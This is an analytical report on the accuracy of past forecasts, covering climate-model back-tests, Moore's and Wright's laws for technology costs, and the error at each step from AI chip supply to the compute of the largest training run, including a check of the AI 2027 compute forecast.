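In *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections* (2020), Hausfather, Drake and colleagues compared 17 projections of global temperature with later observations. Fourteen of the projections came from papers published between 1970 and 1993, and three came from the IPCC's first three reports. Each comparison ran from the projection's publication to the end of 2017, or to the end of the projection if that came first. They counted a projection as consistent with observations if the 95% interval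 for the difference between projected and observed warming included zero.

Ten of the 17 passed. Four of the others projected too much warming and three too little.

A projection can miss because the model is wrong or because people emitted more or less than its makers assumed. The direct way to tell these apart is to put the observed inputs into the old model and run it again. Hausfather and colleagues got much the same information from a ratio. Greenhouse gases and other influences change the balance between the energy the Earth absorbs and the energy it loses, an effect called *radiative forcing* and measured in watts per square metre. The ratio, called the implied transient climate response, is

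TCR = F₂ₓ × ΔT/ΔF

where ΔT is the change in temperature, ΔF is the change in forcing caused by people, and F₂ₓ is the forcing from a doubling of carbon dioxide, 3.7 watts per square metre. If the temperature rose by 0.5 °C while forcing rose by 1 watt per square metre, the implied response to a doubling would be 1.85 °C. An old model with the right response gets the right ratio even if its makers guessed the emissions badly.

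On this measure 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Five of the seven that had failed now passed, and one that had passed now failed.

The ratio splits the total error into two factors:

projected warming / observed warming = (projected forcing / observed forcing) × (projected response / observed response)

James Hansen's 1988 projections are the most famous test case because he presented them to the US Congress. His middle scenario, which he considered perhaps the most plausible, overestimated later warming by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the observed forcing, mostly because Hansen expected more methane and halocarbons. Dividing 1.54 by 1.27 leaves a factor of about 1.21 from the model itself. In orders of magnitude, the total error is 0.19, of which 0.10 comes from the forcing and 0.08 from the model's response to it (figures are rounded). Some of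 the model's share may be an artefact, because the models use air temperature everywhere while the observations use water temperature at sea, which alone makes modelled trends about 7% higher.

The replay also showed that some forecasts were right by luck. Several models of the 1970s assumed that the atmosphere adjusts to forcing at once, which ignores the heat that the oceans slowly absorb and so gives too much warming. They also left out every influence except carbon dioxide, which made the forcing too low, and the two errors largely cancelled. J. Murray Mitchell's 1970 projection scored 0.91 for warming over time but 0.41 for warming per unit of forcing, on a scale where 1 is perfect and anything below 0 is worse than assuming no change. RealClimate (2019), a blog by climate scientists, concluded from the test that current models are right "for mostly the right reasons". That conclusion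 fits the later models better than those of the early 1970s.

Fourteen out of 17 is also weaker evidence than it sounds. The 17 projections are not all separate tests, because three are Hansen's scenarios from one model and two more come from an earlier paper of his. Projections with wide error bars also pass more easily, and the average skill score was 0.69 with or without the correction for forcing. The ratio of warming to forcing works only if the two are roughly proportional, and it failed for Hansen's low scenario, in which forcing stopped rising after 2000 while the modelled climate was still warming in response to earlier increases. The correction starts from forcing, so it does not test the earlier step of converting emissions into gas concentrations, where most of the old projections ran too high.

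The result still favours modelling the causes over extending a trend. Hausfather and colleagues point out that in the early 1970s scientists thought the world had been cooling for several decades. A forecaster who extended that trend would have missed the warming, whereas most of the models got its approximate size right.

### Widening ranges and decisions

Critics often say the cascade makes forecasts useless to the people who need them. Smith and colleagues describe decision-makers who receive an overwhelming amount of information at the end of a modelling project and feel "helplessness and indecision". Some use the average of all the runs instead. That average can hide two clusters of results, and it smooths away the extremes that matter most in designing something like a flood wall.

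Wilby and Dessai reply that planners should start from the decision and use the projections to test it. A low-regret option is worthwhile whichever projection turns out to be right. *Uncertainty about mid to long term*, a guide from the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research, describes a British method of this kind. Analysts list options that meet policy goals in today's climate, compute their costs and benefits under many future scenarios, and keep the options whose benefits exceed their costs across a wide range of those scenarios. Measures that planners can revise later tend to be kept. For some decisions, planning for a single extreme scenario is enough. British regulators, for example, require developers of new nuclear plants to plan for a credible maximum flood scenario, although experts may disagree about what is credible.

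Hawkins and Sutton note that a sea wall must be built for more extreme events when the range of projections is wider, so research that narrows the range can save a lot of money. They also found that uncertainty as a fraction of the expected warming falls at first, because natural variability stays the same size while the expected warming grows. The fraction reaches its minimum about 40 years ahead for the whole globe and about 65 years ahead for the British Isles, then rises because of disagreement among scenarios and models.

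### How far the analogy holds for AI

Emissions scenarios play much the same part in climate projection as investment scenarios do in AI forecasts. Climate modellers usually project the warming that would follow from a given path of emissions, without claiming to know which path people will take. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* similarly takes OpenAI's spending forecasts as given and works out the delay in capability. Forecasters could also test an old formula by putting in the compute that developers actually used and comparing its output with the actual scores.

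Many AI forecasts give a single probability distribution for an arrival date, which requires a probability for each path of investment. Foley argues that there is no basis for assigning probabilities to emissions paths, because emissions depend on future human behaviour. Wigley and Raper did assign them, treating all the IPCC's scenarios as equally likely, and obtained a 90% range for warming of 1.7 to 4.9 °C. Different probabilities for the scenarios would have given a different range from the same climate models.

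The choice of investment scenario should also affect AI forecasts much sooner than the choice of emissions scenario affects climate projections. The climate responds slowly, so the choice of emissions scenario makes little difference for decades. Most of the world's AI chips were bought recently, so a cut in spending would affect the largest training runs within a few years.

The physics behind climate models has no full counterpart in AI. Energy that enters the climate system must leave it or warm something, and this constrains a model even in conditions that nobody has observed. Foley notes that modellers also rely on approximations based on the present climate and evidence about past ones, which may fail under different conditions. In the AI chain, comparable constraints exist only near the start. A developer cannot use more chips than exist, or more FLOP than those chips can perform in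 the time available. But no such rule fixes how much a FLOP reduces loss, or how much a fall in loss raises a score. Scaling laws resemble the climate modellers' approximations, but with fewer physical constraints to limit their errors.

AI forecasters also have only a handful of structural models of AI progress to compare, and some build on others, as Davidson's does on Cotra's. Lehner and colleagues used 28 climate models from CMIP5 and 21 from CMIP6, and even those are not fully independent of one another. Because the AI models are so few and some are related, forecasters can infer little from their agreement about how wrong the models might be.

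The track records of AI forecasts are also short. Hausfather and colleagues left the IPCC's 2007 projections out of their main analysis because ten years of observations were too few to judge them, and most compute-based AI forecasts are younger than that. However, the time needed depends on how quickly the trend outgrows the noise. Training compute grows so fast that a badly wrong growth rate becomes obvious within a few years. The later links in the chain are harder to check because AI benchmarks saturate and are replaced, whereas scientists have measured temperature in the same unit since long before the first climate models.

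Finally, a replay separates input error from model error cleanly only if the input does not depend on the output. Warming affects emissions slowly, through policy, but investment in AI chips can respond within months to the capabilities of new models. Suppose a forecaster underestimates how much capability a given amount of compute will produce. The better models then attract more investment than expected, so compute also exceeds the forecast. A replay with observed compute would count part of the miss as investment-forecast error, even though the mistake began in the formula for capability.

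## How well industrial laws have forecast technology in back-tests

Researchers have checked old forecasts of industrial costs against actual costs, much as climate scientists checked old projections, but with far more cases. They tested two formulas, one based on time and the other on production.

### Moore's law and Wright's law

In its general form, Moore's law states that the cost of a technology falls by a constant percentage each year:

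C = C₀·e^(−rt)

C₀ is the starting cost, t is the number of years since then, and r is the yearly rate of decline. Wright's law comes from Theodore Wright's 1936 study of aeroplanes. It states that cost falls by a constant percentage each time cumulative production, the total number of units ever made, doubles:

C = B·x^(−w)

Here x is cumulative production, B is the cost when x equals one, and w measures how strongly cost responds to production. For solar panels w is about 0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production cuts the price by about 23%.

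If Moore's law is right, costs fall over time no matter how much anyone buys. If Wright's law describes a real cause, a government or company can make a technology cheaper by ordering more of it. But the two laws are hard to tell apart in past data. As Devendra Sahal pointed out in 1979, if cumulative production grows exponentially at rate g, Wright's law turns into Moore's law with r = wg. For solar panels, g is 0.318 and w is 0.380, which gives a predicted cost decline of 0.121 a year, the same as the measured decline.

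### Three back-tests

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013), in *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, collected yearly costs and production for 62 technologies, with records of 10 to 39 years. For each past year they fitted a law to the earlier data and forecast every later year on record. They compared five laws this way, including Moore's and Wright's, and obtained 37,745 forecast errors. A sixth law, which combined time with cumulative production, fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

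Wright's law forecast best, with Moore's law close behind. For all five laws, the square root of the error, measured in orders of magnitude (OOMs), began at 0.16 to 0.19 and grew by about 0.026 a year. Squaring this gives a typical error of 0.09 OOM (about 24%) after five years and 0.19 OOM (about 55%) after ten. The choice of law mattered little, as differences between technologies were about ten times as large as differences between laws.

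Farmer and Lafond tested only Moore's law, in the random-walk form described earlier. They started each forecast from the latest cost, whereas Nagy and colleagues had started from a fitted line, which can miss the present cost. They estimated each growth rate from five yearly changes, so that short records would still yield many tests. They made 6,391 forecasts, up to 20 years ahead, for 53 technologies.

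*How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) back-tested Wright's law on 51 products, assuming that the forecaster knew future production exactly. Even with this advantage, Wright's law only slightly outperformed Moore's law, and their forecasts usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts.

| Back-test | Technologies | Law | Typical error at 5 years | Typical error at 10 years |
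|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nagy and colleagues | 62 | Five laws, including both | 0.09 OOM | 0.19 OOM |
| Farmer and Lafond | 53 | Moore's | 0.12 OOM | 0.22 OOM |
| Lafond and colleagues | 51 | Wright's, with production known | 0.11 OOM | 0.19 OOM |

The last two rows are standard deviations calculated from the fitted error formulas for a technology with a yearly shock of 7%, near the middle of Farmer and Lafond's list. They are not strictly comparable with the first row, but the typical five-year error is roughly 25–35% in all three tests.

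Computer hardware is harder to forecast. The same formula with the same five yearly changes gives five-year errors of 0.42 OOM for transistors, 0.56 for hard disks and 0.67 for DRAM, the main type of computer memory. At ten years, the errors are 0.74, 0.99 and 1.18 OOM. Using the longer record of 37 yearly changes available for transistors reduces their errors to 0.33 OOM at five years and 0.50 at ten.

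### Whether the error ranges held

In Farmer and Lafond's test, the simple random walk gave forecast ranges that were too narrow. Squared errors were about twice as large as the model predicted. If errors are normally distributed, a range meant to contain 95% of outcomes would then contain only about 83%.

The cause they proposed was that shocks carry over from one year to the next. If a share θ of each year's shock recurs the following year, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead, from m past changes, becomes

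K²/(1 + θ²) × [−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(τ + τ²/m)]

where K is the typical yearly shock, as before. With θ = 0 this reduces to the earlier formula. Farmer and Lafond found that θ = 0.63 matched the errors at horizons from one to 20 years, and the overall distribution of errors also passed their statistical test. Forecasts more than 11 years ahead tended to overstate progress, although few technologies had records long enough to test this.

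This agreement is weaker evidence than it first appears, because Farmer and Lafond chose θ = 0.63 to fit the same errors they used to test it. When they estimated θ from the individual cost records instead, the average was only 0.25, and the test rejected that value. Still, a single number had to fit 20 horizons, and the fit could easily have failed. Lafond and colleagues used the average from the individual records, 0.19, without tuning it to the errors, and the errors of Wright's law stayed within the range that their simulations predicted. Fitting the errors directly would have given a value nearer 0.4, which also varied with the length of the past record. They took this as a sign that the model was not quite right.

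The choice of technologies probably makes the laws look more accurate than they are, and by more than the choice of θ does. Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil and nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. That choice required the full record, which a forecaster at the time would not have had. The data also come largely from published studies of falling costs, and many of the chemical series come from a 1972 book by the Boston Consulting Group. The tests therefore show how well the laws work for technologies that kept improving, which a new technology may not do.

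### The five-year error for AI chips

None of the three back-tests includes AI chips, so any estimate of forecast error for them has to rely on data from other technologies. Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar grows 49% a year, with a 90% interval of 36% to 66%. Over five years, that rate would multiply performance per dollar by 7.3, and the interval would give a range of 4.7 to 12.6. This range reflects only uncertainty in the average growth rate, not future shocks.

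The size of the shocks can be estimated from the line Farmer and Lafond fitted between shock size and rate of improvement, K = 0.02 + 0.76r. Performance per dollar grows by 49% a year, so r = 0.40 in natural logs and K = 0.32, or 0.14 OOM. Epoch AI's own data give a similar figure. Performance per dollar rose by 23% between chips bought in 2023 and those bought in 2024, and by 91% between 2024 and 2025 purchases. The standard deviation of those two changes, in natural logs, is 0.31. Two changes are weak evidence, but the figure also lies between those for transistors (0.24) and DRAM (0.38).

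Over five years, shocks of this size that carry over with θ = 0.63 produce an error of 0.41 OOM. Uncertainty in the growth rate, taken from its published interval, adds an independent error of 0.13 OOM. The combined error is 0.43 OOM, a factor of 2.7, or about two and a half years of progress. Two-thirds of outcomes should fall between 2.7 and 20 times today's performance per dollar, and 90% between 1.4 and 38 times.

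The result depends on how well anyone can know the growth rate from so short a record:

| Basis for the growth-rate error | Independent shocks | Shocks that carry over (θ = 0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's published interval | 0.34 OOM | 0.43 OOM |
| Nine years of past data | 0.39 OOM | 0.51 OOM |
| The 2.75 years that Epoch AI's trend covers | 0.53 OOM | 0.65 OOM |

Epoch AI calculated its interval by resampling quarterly figures around a steady trend. If shocks are permanent, as in Farmer and Lafond's model, 2.75 years of data leave the growth rate about three times as uncertain as that interval implies. The middle row allows for the possibility that the trend is older than Epoch AI's series. Nvidia's GB300, which first appears in the sales data in 2025, is about 37 times as cost-effective as its P100 was in 2016. That is also 49% a year, although it compares two individual chips instead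 of everything buyers purchased.

All of these figures could be too high. If the stall of 2023 and early 2024 was a temporary shock, the five-year error is nearer 0.2 OOM. Three years of data are too few to tell whether it was.

The worked example of a forecasting chain used an invented error of 0.15 OOM for performance per dollar, the first link. Replacing it with 0.43, about three times as large, raises the supply side's share of the final variance from 11% to 24%, but widens the range of the forecast score only slightly, from 19–81% to 17–83%.

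The calculation for energy efficiency is rougher because Rahman gives a growth rate of 40% a year for leading hardware but no interval. At that rate, Farmer and Lafond's line implies a yearly shock of 0.12 OOM, and correlated shocks of that size add up to 0.35 OOM over five years, not counting any error in the growth rate. This assumes that energy efficiency is as volatile as cost, which none of the back-tests examined. The leading chip may also not be the one that most data centers use. Rahman lists a Meta chip that performs up to 50% more operations per watt than Nvidia's H100, a difference of more than a year of progress at the 40% rate.

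### Spending and use

Back-tests of cost don't show how well spending can be forecast, and spending is the larger source of growth in training compute. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year. If they rose 2.5-fold instead, training compute would be 0.73 orders of magnitude lower after five years. This difference is larger than the whole estimated error in chip performance per dollar.

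Quantities are also harder to extrapolate than costs. Farmer and Lafond found that production was more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and they had no good way to estimate the error in production forecasts. In their example, extending solar power's past growth implied that it could supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027, whereas an optimistic scenario from the International Energy Agency had solar panels generating 16% of electricity by 2050.

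Wright's law predicts cost from cumulative production, so errors in forecasting production carry over into the cost forecast. Lafond and colleagues avoided this problem by assuming that production was known. In practice, a forecaster who overestimated cumulative DRAM production by a factor of two would predict a cost about 38% too low, given the exponent w of 0.68 in their data.

The choice between the laws matters most when investment trends change. Nagy and colleagues note that their database has too few cases where production departed from exponential growth to tell the two laws apart. They also think Moore's law may do much worse over long periods. *Will national renewable costs continue declining?* (2026) forecasts solar and wind costs and finds that the laws agree if deployment keeps growing at its current rate but diverge otherwise. For AI, Wright's law would imply that a fall in chip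 purchases also slows the decline in chip prices, so errors in forecasts of spending and of performance per dollar would be positively correlated.

There is little evidence so far that performance per dollar improves faster when sales of AI chips grow faster. Sales grew fastest in 2023, when performance per dollar was almost flat. But AI chips share factories and techniques with other chips, so their own sales may be the wrong measure of cumulative production. A rush of orders can also keep prices high even while costs fall.

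Performance per dollar also depends on who is buying. At the end of 2025, Google's TPU v6e offered 2.5 times as much rated performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, a gap equal to 2.3 years of progress at the average rate. Part of that gap exists because Epoch AI uses procurement cost for Google's chips but sale price, which includes Nvidia's profit margin, for the GB300. If Nvidia cut its margin, performance per dollar would rise without any change in technology.

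The performance figure is a rated specification. Epoch AI multiplies a chip's peak operations per second by the number of bits in each operation, and counts chips when they are sold, even if they haven't been switched on. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page describes a newer index for comparing how chips run trained models, which also accounts for memory and communication between chips. A forecast could therefore get rated speed per dollar right and still give the wrong amount of useful work, even before considering how companies divide their chips between training and other uses.

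## From chip supply to the largest training run: evidence from accounts and disclosures

A forecaster estimates the compute of one training run by multiplying the world's stock of AI chips by a series of fractions: the share already running in data centers, the share of those that one developer uses, the share of that developer's compute that goes to research, the share of research compute that goes to final training runs, and the fraction of their rated speed that the chips achieve. A given percentage error in any of these produces the same percentage error in the result. Developers publish few of these fractions, so analysts infer them from chip makers' earnings, statements about electrical power, and the documents companies file before going public.

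### Chips sold and chips running

Epoch AI's sales estimates depend on assumed chip prices, because buyers negotiate the real ones in private. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives $25,000 to $32,000 for an H100 or H200 sold in 2024 and $33,000 to $42,000 for a GB200, a Blackwell chip. The estimates can be checked against an announcement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, that the company had shipped 4 million chips of the H100's generation and 3 million Blackwells outside China by October 2025. Epoch AI's model estimated 4.3 million and 2.54 million. Because a Blackwell counts as about 2.5 H100s, Huang's figures imply roughly 0.9 million more H100-equivalents than the model, or about 5% of the world total at the time. No similar check exists for Google's own chips, called TPUs, because Google does not disclose how many it buys. Epoch AI infers the number from the revenue of Broadcom, which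 supplies them, and an estimate of what they cost to make.

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, but only 12 to 16 million were operating. The estimate is 16 million if chips take one quarter to go from sale to use, and 12 million if they take two. The delay matters because the stock is growing fast. If it triples every year, the stock was 76% of today's level three months ago and 58% six months ago.

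There is little evidence on how long chips take to go from sale to use. CoreWeave, a company that rents out AI chips, reported in May 2025 that installation took about three months, and later that year that it took weeks. Overheating racks delayed many Blackwell installations by months in early 2025. An average delay can mislead. Epoch AI describes an extreme case in which two-thirds of chips wait a year in storage and the rest start running immediately. If the total number of chips sold triples every year, 56% of them would be running in that case, compared with 33% if every chip were delayed by a year.

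Sales have kept rising since then. Epoch AI's *Publications* page for November 2026 lists Broadcom's third-quarter TPU shipments at 2 million H100-equivalents, a tenth of the computing power that all chip makers had sold by the end of 2025. Broadcom shipped about 65% more TPUs than in the previous quarter, and their total computing power doubled because the newer chips are also faster.

### One developer's share

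OpenAI is the only leading developer that has published its total capacity over time, measured in electrical power. Its data centers had 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and an estimated 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how to convert these figures into chips. Including its share of the server and other equipment, an H100 draws about 1,450 watts, while a GB200 draws about 2,090 watts but does the work of 2.5 H100s. So 1.9 gigawatts could run 1.3 million H100-equivalents if every chip were an H100, or 2.3 million if every chip were a GB200. Epoch AI assumes that the chips OpenAI added each year matched the mix Nvidia was selling, allowing for the installation delay.

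It is also unclear whether OpenAI counted only computing equipment or the whole building, including cooling. Epoch AI gives a 10% chance that it counted the whole building, in which case the total would be little more than a million. The combined estimate for the end of 2025 is 1.74 million H100-equivalents, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. This interval corresponds to a typical error of 0.07 OOM, which is small for a figure that no company has published.

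Epoch AI made a second estimate by dividing the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on rented computing in 2025 by market prices per chip-hour. The result, 1.64 million chips, is within 6% of the first estimate. For the end of 2024, however, the spending method gives 506,000 chips and the power method gives 384,000, a gap of about 30%. Both figures probably exclude the chips Microsoft uses to run OpenAI's models for its own customers, which could raise the total by up to about 25%.

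Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) gives comparable estimates for four other developers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | Its own power figures |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | Google's chip purchases, and estimates of how it divides them |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | A power figure in an OpenAI memo to investors |
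| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | Meta's chip purchases, and analysts' estimates of how it divides them |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | Company statements about its data centers |

The intervals for DeepMind and Meta are wide because Google and Meta also use AI chips for advertising and, in Google's case, for cloud customers. Google's finance chief said that about half of the company's machine-learning compute went to the cloud business in 2025, but this half includes some use of DeepMind's models. Epoch AI had to guess DeepMind's part of each half, and estimated DeepMind's share of the total at 32% to 67%. Anthropic's figure comes from a memo by a rival that may have an interest in the answer. The memo put Anthropic's power capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's, although Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much on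 computing that year. Cheaper chips or growth late in the year could explain part of the difference.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million chips, which is 38% of the operating stock if 16 million chips were running and 51% if 12 million were. OpenAI's share is between 11% and 15%. The estimate of OpenAI's compute barely depends on the number of chips sold worldwide, so an error in that number has little effect on it. A forecast for 2030, however, has no power disclosure to start from, so it has to multiply a projected world stock by a projected share.

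### Research and final runs

A developer splits its compute between research and *inference*, running finished models for users. Epoch AI estimated OpenAI's split for 2024 from press reports of documents shown to investors. OpenAI spent $3 billion on training and $1.8 billion on inference, and recorded another $1 billion for research compute whose cost it was spreading over several years. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted $2 billion for that item, so research and training made up $5 billion of the $6.8 billion total, or 74%. In 2025 their share was about half.

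*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Tom's Hardware, 2026) uses the company's filing for a stock-market listing to calculate that at least 66% of the $8.95 billion it spent on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 went to training, research and internal use. A year earlier the share was at least 52%. The category includes Anthropic's own use of its Claude models, and the company does not disclose how it divides its shared pool of compute. Overall, the research share has ranged from roughly one half to three-quarters, and it can change considerably at one company within a year.

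Most research compute does not go to the runs that produce released models. It goes to experiments at various scales, generating training data, and models that the company never releases. Two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, disclosed their spending on research compute when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared it with the estimated cost of the final runs behind the models that each company released, shifting the release window by one quarter because companies pay for a run before the model comes out. They converted FLOP to dollars with the formula

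cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

*Utilisation* is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that a run achieves. For most models, the estimates used a peak speed of 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, a utilisation of 15% to 35% for pretraining, and a price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour.

| Company | Research compute spending | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|
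| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% |

The shares are similar for companies whose budgets differ by a factor of 35, which suggests that a small final-run share is normal. Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to have higher shares, because these companies can copy methods that others have tested. MiniMax fits that expectation and Z.ai does not, but the error bars on all three companies' shares are wide. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on the cost of its video model Hailuo 02, which Denain and Wu estimated at $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. This is a lower bound, because they could not remove the research spending on Hailuo from the total.

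OpenAI's figure depends on how it accounts for research compute. If it spread the cost over four years instead of two, its research spending in 2024 would be $7 billion and the final-run share about 7%.

These are shares of spending, not of FLOP. Experiments leave chips idle more often than final runs do, so final runs account for a larger share of the FLOP than of the spending. A forecaster can allow for this by treating the spending share as a share of chip time and applying the utilisation rate of final runs only to that time.

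### Utilisation and duration

Developers rarely publish utilisation. It is lower in reinforcement learning than in other types of training because the model spends much of the time generating answers instead of learning from them. Denain and Wu give a range of 5% to 20% for reinforcement learning in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix, which shows how little outsiders know about it.

The chip's rated speed also depends on how precisely it stores each number. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion on 8-bit numbers. Epoch AI counts H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed, while Denain and Wu assume 16-bit training unless the developer states otherwise. Using the 8-bit speed for a 16-bit run would double the estimated FLOP, an error of 0.3 orders of magnitude.

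A run's size can also be estimated from its length and the number of chips it uses. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 was trained on 40,000 to 100,000 H100s for 90 to 165 days. It based the chip count partly on satellite images of a Microsoft site in Arizona. The geometric midpoints of these ranges are about 63,000 chips and 122 days, which give 185 million chip-hours. At a utilisation of 30%, that comes to about 2 × 10²⁶ FLOP. If the ranges cover 80% of the possibilities and their errors are independent, the typical error in chip-hours is 0.19 OOM. Even for this well-studied run, the estimate is less certain than the one for OpenAI's whole fleet.

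Timing also affects how large a run can be. OpenAI's compute grew about 4.5-fold during 2025. If growth was steady, a three-month run using a fixed fraction of the chips would have been about three times as large in the last quarter as in the first. A forecast of yearly averages cannot capture this difference.

### From a year of chips to one run

OpenAI's fleet grew from 384,000 to 1.74 million H100-equivalents during 2025, so it averaged between 0.9 and 1.1 million, depending on the shape of the growth. Take one million. A year has 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds, and at 9.89 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second the fleet could perform 3.1 × 10²⁸ FLOP. If half of it went to research, 10% of that to final runs, and those runs achieved 30% of rated speed, the final runs would total

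3.1 × 10²⁸ × 0.5 × 0.10 × 0.30 ≈ 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP

With a final-run share of 5% and a utilisation of 15%, the total is 1.2 × 10²⁶. With a share of 25% and a utilisation of 35%, it is 1.4 × 10²⁷, almost twelve times as much from the same number of chips.

Both extremes require two unlikely values at once. The table below treats each range as a 90% interval and combines the errors with the variance formula.

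| Quantity | Value used | Range | Typical error | Share of variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average fleet | 1.0 million | 0.72–1.26 million | 0.07 OOM | 8% |
| Share for research | 50% | 50–74% | 0.05 OOM | 4% |
| Share of that for final runs | 10% | 5–25% | 0.21 OOM | 69% |
| Utilisation | 30% | 15–35% | 0.11 OOM | 19% |

The total error is 0.26 orders of magnitude (OOM), or a factor of 1.8, and the 90% interval extends a factor of about 2.6 in either direction. More than two-thirds of the variance comes from the final-run share, for which there are three data points. Knowing exactly how many chips OpenAI used would reduce the error only from 0.26 to 0.25 OOM.

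The two largest errors, in utilisation and in the final-run share, may not be independent. Denain and Wu assumed a utilisation to estimate the cost of the Chinese companies' runs. If the true utilisation was half what they assumed, the runs took twice as many chip-hours and the final-run share should be twice as high. But each chip-hour then yielded half as many FLOP, so the total is the same. The table therefore overstates the uncertainty about those past runs. The two errors don't cancel for GPT-4.5, because Epoch AI estimated its cost from chips and days.

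The final-run share covers every model that a company released in the period, so the largest run is smaller than the total. At about $2.10 each, GPT-4.5's estimated chip-hours would cost roughly $390 million, around 80% of the $480 million that Epoch AI's figures imply for all of OpenAI's final runs. At MiniMax, Hailuo 02 made up about 40% of the training compute. With these two proportions, the largest run in the example would be between 2 × 10²⁶ and 4 × 10²⁶ FLOP. Forecasters who skip this step always overestimate the largest run, by up to 0.4 OOM at these proportions.

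### When supply and the largest run diverge

Companies choose the fractions that the worked example treats as fixed. According to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably used less compute in its final run than GPT-4.5, released earlier that year. Yet OpenAI's research compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A forecaster who kept the final-run share constant would have predicted a run almost twice as expensive as the last one.

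Epoch AI says GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 because new post-training methods gave better results for each additional FLOP. OpenAI could apply them to a smaller model without waiting several months for a pretraining run. Applying them to a model as large as GPT-4.5 would have needed more experiments and more training data, and competitors were already ahead in programming. GPT-5 still probably cost more to develop overall than GPT-4.5, because the experiments used more compute.

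Epoch AI expected the decline to be temporary because compute used after pretraining was growing so fast that it would soon make up a large part of the whole run, and further growth would then raise the total. It predicted that GPT-6 would use more training compute than GPT-4.5. It also noted possible obstacles, including a shortage of good training data and tasks, and the problem of defining whether a small model's training compute includes that of a large model that generated its training data.

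For years at a time, the most capable model may not be the one trained with the most compute. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most of the leading models used less than three times its training compute, according to Epoch AI. At the fivefold yearly growth of the largest runs, compute would have increased more than 50-fold over that time. A forecaster who projects the largest run correctly could still use the wrong compute figure for the most capable model in the next step of the forecast.

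OpenAI's compute also grew faster than the world's stock of AI chips, at about fourfold a year in 2024 and 2025 compared with about threefold for the world's stock in 2025. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the operating stock at the end of 2025. If their combined share starts at 20% and the two growth rates continue, it doubles in about two and a half years and passes 80% within five. The share cannot exceed 100%, so the gap between the growth rates cannot last indefinitely.

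The gap in growth rates appears to have persisted into 2026. The world's rated capacity grew 2.6-fold in the year covered by Epoch AI's November count. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* page, compute spending is growing fourfold a year at Anthropic and threefold at OpenAI. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If leading developers' compute grows fourfold a year and the world's grows 2.6-fold, a 20% share of the world's compute would reach 100% in less than four years.

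Once the leaders can no longer take over other people's chips, their compute can grow only as fast as the world's. If supply then grew 2.6-fold a year, extrapolating fourfold annual growth for five years would overestimate their compute by a factor of more than eight. Epoch AI calculates that to sustain fourfold growth, the industry would have to more than double its investment every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027. It thinks this would be feasible only if AI began to speed up economic growth dramatically.

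How soon this limit arrives depends partly on whether developers can pay for the chips. Tom's Hardware counts about $800 billion of computing contracts in Anthropic's filing. The five largest would cost an average of $103 billion a year, more than twice the company's annualized revenue in the second quarter of 2026. However, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (2026) reports that revenue in that quarter was almost 15 times its level a year earlier, while compute and infrastructure costs were four times as high. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) uses Anthropic as a test case and argues that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit.

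Contracts give forecasters evidence about a developer's future share of computing power that price trends cannot provide, but some are easy to cancel. Either side can cancel Anthropic's agreement with SpaceXAI, worth up to $120.5 billion, on 90 days' notice from early 2027.

### The AI 2027 compute forecast

*AI 2027* is a scenario, published in April 2025, in which AI systems surpass human researchers by the end of 2027. Its compute supplement, *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), projected every step from chip factories to training runs, so comparing each step with later data can show where its errors entered.

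| Quantity | Dean's forecast | Later estimate | Forecast divided by estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| World stock of AI chips, end of 2025 | 18 million H100-equivalents | 20 million sold | 0.9 |
| Leading developer's average compute in 2025 | 1 million H100-equivalents | 0.9–1.1 million (OpenAI) | About 1 |
| Leading developer's compute cost in 2025 | $16 billion | $16.3 billion (OpenAI) | About 1 |
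| Largest training run by February 2026 | 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP (largest known) | 8 |

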